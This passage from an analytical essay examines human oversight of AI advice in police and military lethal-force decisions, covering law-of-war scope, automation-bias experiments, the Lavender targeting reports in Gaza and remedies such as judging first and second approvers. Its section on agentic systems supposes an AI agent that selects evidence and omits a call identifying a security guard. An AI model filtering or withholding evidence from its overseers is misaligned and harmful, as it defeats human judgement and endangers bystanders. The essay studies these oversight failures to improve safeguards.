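Hardly any of these rules apply to police responding to an active shooting. Article 57 covers armed conflict, which a school shooting is not. Directive 3000.09 and S.4113 cover only the Defense Department. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers civil wars as well as international ones for states that accepted a 2001 amendment, but it excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol would probably have the same limit unless governments broadened its scope.

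American police must follow the Constitution, state law and their departments' policies rather than military rules. Applying the law of war to them would often lower the standard for using lethal force, because soldiers may kill an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment.

Human rights law has its own duty of precaution, which Russia broke in the Moscow theatre siege. This duty covers soldiers who do police work. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of three Irish Republican Army members whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no weapons or detonator with them. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly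 because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. In Europe, a police force that gave its officers software with a known error rate would face the same objection if it had not planned for mistaken labels.

When American troops respond to an emergency at home, the directive should still govern their weapons, because it applies to the department's equipment wherever troops use it, but the law of war would not govern their choice of targets. In Haiti, the rules for the drone operators depend on whether the fighting between the government and the gangs counts as an armed conflict. If it does, the operators may attack gang members who are taking part in the fighting, provided they take feasible precautions and keep civilian harm proportionate. Otherwise, the stricter rules for police apply.

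## Whether people who decide with AI advice use their own judgement

Requiring human judgement protects bystanders only if the person in charge notices when the software is wrong and is willing to overrule it. People can fail through *automation bias*, which is following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or through *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting its advice when they have good reason to trust it.

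Trusting an automated system too much and wrongly rejecting its output have both led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missiles killed three people. Failures in the Patriot system's automated tracking contributed, as did a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

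### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know its responses were random.

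| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after a disagreement with the robot. The robot's appearance made little difference to how often participants deferred to it. They deferred 67.9% of the time to a humanlike robot and 65.1% of the time to a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

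Deferring to a partner who knows more can be sensible, but participants in the second experiment had no evidence that the robot did. They rated it as better at the task than they were, although nobody had told them whether its earlier answers were right. They were also relying on their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting. An officer looking at a man's hands has much better evidence than the participants had, so the result is more relevant to a remote pilot who sees a blurred figure in a dark room with the label "armed" beside it.

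### Whether knowledge and training help

Horowitz and Kahn tested a larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers in about 20% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

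These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's answer, so they can't be compared directly with the much higher rates in the drone experiments. Across all rounds with advice, human or AI, people changed their answers 23% of the time. If the advice differed from their answers half the time, and hardly anyone changed an answer that the advice matched, then people changed their answers in about 46% of the rounds where the advice differed, and some of them were right to.

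Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The study's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

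The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This seems too high, because the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, and people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but their training may not have caused it. They had chosen a military career, they did much better in the practice rounds, and the two surveys took place three years apart. They also made their decisions at a screen, in no physical danger.

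In studies from other fields, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine and none in four. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because online volunteers have little reason to check advice carefully.

But experts can also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence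 use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians advised by a language model also deferred to it when it was wrong.

One of the researchers behind an experiment on military strikes reports in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. This seems to be evidence against automation bias, and the researcher complains that people often assert such bias in targeting without evidence. That is a fair warning, but people can trust an AI system less than they trust human officers and still trust it too much.

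### Advice about whose lives to save

An AI-assisted system can influence people's values as well as their beliefs about who is dangerous. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months. 41 of them had a robot adviser and 21 had a human one. The cadets then had to divide the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians to about 4 million.

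The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice. The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect.

All the cadets heard the advice in the same order, and no group answered again without advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked repeatedly. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the weight v in L = B + vO. If a police department buys a system that recommends whatever minimises total deaths, its officers may adopt v = 1 without considering whether they agree with it.

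### Why people give way

Uncertainty seems to be an important reason people defer to AI advice. In both drone experiments, people who switched to the AI's answer had earlier rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their own. Time pressure probably adds to this. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched to AI advice slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave people both less time and a worse view, so the effect of time alone is unclear. The drone participants had no time limit and still switched in most disagreements.

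An officer far from the scene may not see the evidence they would need to disagree with the AI's advice. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, found that accurate decisions depend on where officers look. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect had increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18% to 71%. A remote pilot can't do this if the camera doesn't show the hand clearly.

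Advice that people receive before they examine the evidence can also affect where they look. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers secretly shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the computer's top choice. An "armed" label might similarly lead an officer to search for a gun and overlook a security badge. It might also make the officer more ready to fire before seeing anything. In *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, the scenario and the suspect's behaviour had this effect, though the simulator included no AI advice.

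Fear of blame gives people another reason to follow a machine. If an officer overrules a correct alert and the gunman kills someone, investigators will see from the record that the software was right and he was wrong. If he follows a false alert, he can say he relied on approved equipment. But people tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, which could make him hesitate to shoot even when the software advises it. None of these experiments measured the fear of blame for overruling a machine. Participants in the drone experiments had no career to protect and still gave way to the machine, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation.

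More accurate software may make people less likely to use their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers who have seen 200 correct labels in a row have little reason to examine the next one. Better software may still reduce mistakes overall, but officers will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

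### The AI target lists in Gaza

The best-known claims about people approving an AI system's targets concern Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, officers mainly checked that the target was a man.

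Two of the officers also told Abraham that the army had allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The sources said it had approved strikes on some senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

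Replying to the +972 investigation, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. It also denied carrying out strikes when the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

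If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a target is male, but is hardly enough to establish whether he is a fighter. An officer who approves a name after so short a check may know that the list contains mistakes but be following orders to trust it, which would not be automation bias. In that case, training him to be more sceptical would achieve little unless his commanders also gave him time to check and permission to refuse.

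People also decided how many civilian deaths to permit. Even if the target list has no errors, an army that accepts 15 civilian deaths for one junior fighter can kill 15 bystanders for each junior fighter it targets.

### When software selects the evidence

In the experiments on identification, people saw their own evidence as well as the advice. But the AI agents that Davidovic criticises select and interpret the evidence before a commander sees it. They can also change their plans as they go, for instance by rating a radar signal as more dangerous because a similar one in their memory came before an ambush.

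Her minimum standard is that a person's judgement must help explain why a target was hit. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer didn't pass on video proof of his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

According to the defence website War on the Rocks (2026), a commander with ordinary automation bias sees several targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends, whereas a commander whose software filters the choices may never see the alternatives.

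Davidovic considers three replies. The first is that people test the agent before using it, but she thinks the judgement they use in testing is too remote from a plan that the agent keeps revising. The second is that people could monitor the agent, but they would probably need another AI system's help, because the agent processes too much data too quickly. The third is that a person could still make the final decision, but that person would rely on evidence the agent had chosen, and so would be in the prosecutor's position.

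Her argument is strongest when an AI system leaves out evidence. Suppose an agent combines a school's camera images with emergency calls and shows police a clip of a man with a gun, but omits a teacher's call saying that the man is the security guard. An officer may examine the clip carefully and still shoot the guard, because the officer doesn't know about the call.

A final check can still matter, for instance if a commander refuses to attack until he has seen the original images. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that, ideally, leaving technical details to software gives people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is legal. The extra time helps only if they can trust the facts they need to answer those questions.

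West Midlands Police in England relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot assistant when it decided to stop Israeli football fans from travelling to a match in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026). The error was in the evidence, as Davidovic would expect. The police could have checked the claims against other records before deciding, but officers in an active shooting would not have that opportunity.

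Militaries are already moving towards such systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites the US defence department's June 2026 announcement of an "Agent Network" for battle management and targeting. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the department's process for buying software has no fixed step before the main development phase to check that human oversight of a targeting system is technically possible.

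Davidovic recommends testing AI agents together with the people who will use them, and programming some steps so that a language model can't reinterpret them. For police, one such step could be passing on every report that contradicts an identification. Testers could also withhold an important image or call and see whether officers ask for it.

### Remedies and the time they need

Asking people to judge before they see the advice is a popular remedy. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports experiments on matching faces, cites preliminary evidence that judging first reduces reliance on wrong advice. It can't be enough by itself, because participants in the drone and aircraft experiments answered first and many still deferred to the advice. Police could use a simple version in a two-minute attack without losing time. The software would show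 officers where to look without indicating whether the person there is armed.

Telling people how reliable the software is may help those who know how to use the information. The West Point cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively (8.5% compared with 4.6%). This information made little difference to the matched members of the public. General warnings seem to have little effect, since Holbrook's robot said that it could be wrong and still swayed people. An officer in a corridor has no time to interpret a probability, but he could act on a simple signal, such as "unconfirmed", if he had practised with it.

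Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, which supports displaying the danger to operators and the danger to bystanders separately. Their cadets heard the two recommendations one after the other, so the experiment didn't test such a display. A commander in a siege could use one to compare an explosive with further negotiation. In a two-minute attack, nobody will have time to debate the value of v, so police need to have settled the trade-off beforehand.

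A second approver helps only if he makes his own assessment. If each reviewer accepts a false label half the time, two independent reviewers would both accept it a quarter of the time, but if the second simply trusts the first, both would accept it half the time. The second reviewer should therefore see the original images before learning what the first decided. This takes time, so it suits a siege much better than a fast attack. At Kenwood High School, staff took up to two minutes to review and cancel the false alert. However, a colleague who is already watching a remote pilot's video could have the power to stop a shot without having to approve every one.

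Training takes no time during an attack. *A Cognitive View of Policing* reports a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers, in which training led officers to consider more explanations for a person's behaviour. The trained officers used force less often and were less likely to be injured. The trial didn't involve AI advice or focus on active shooters. Departments could build on it by adding false AI labels to their drills, such as a guard marked as the gunman, and recording how often officers notice the error.
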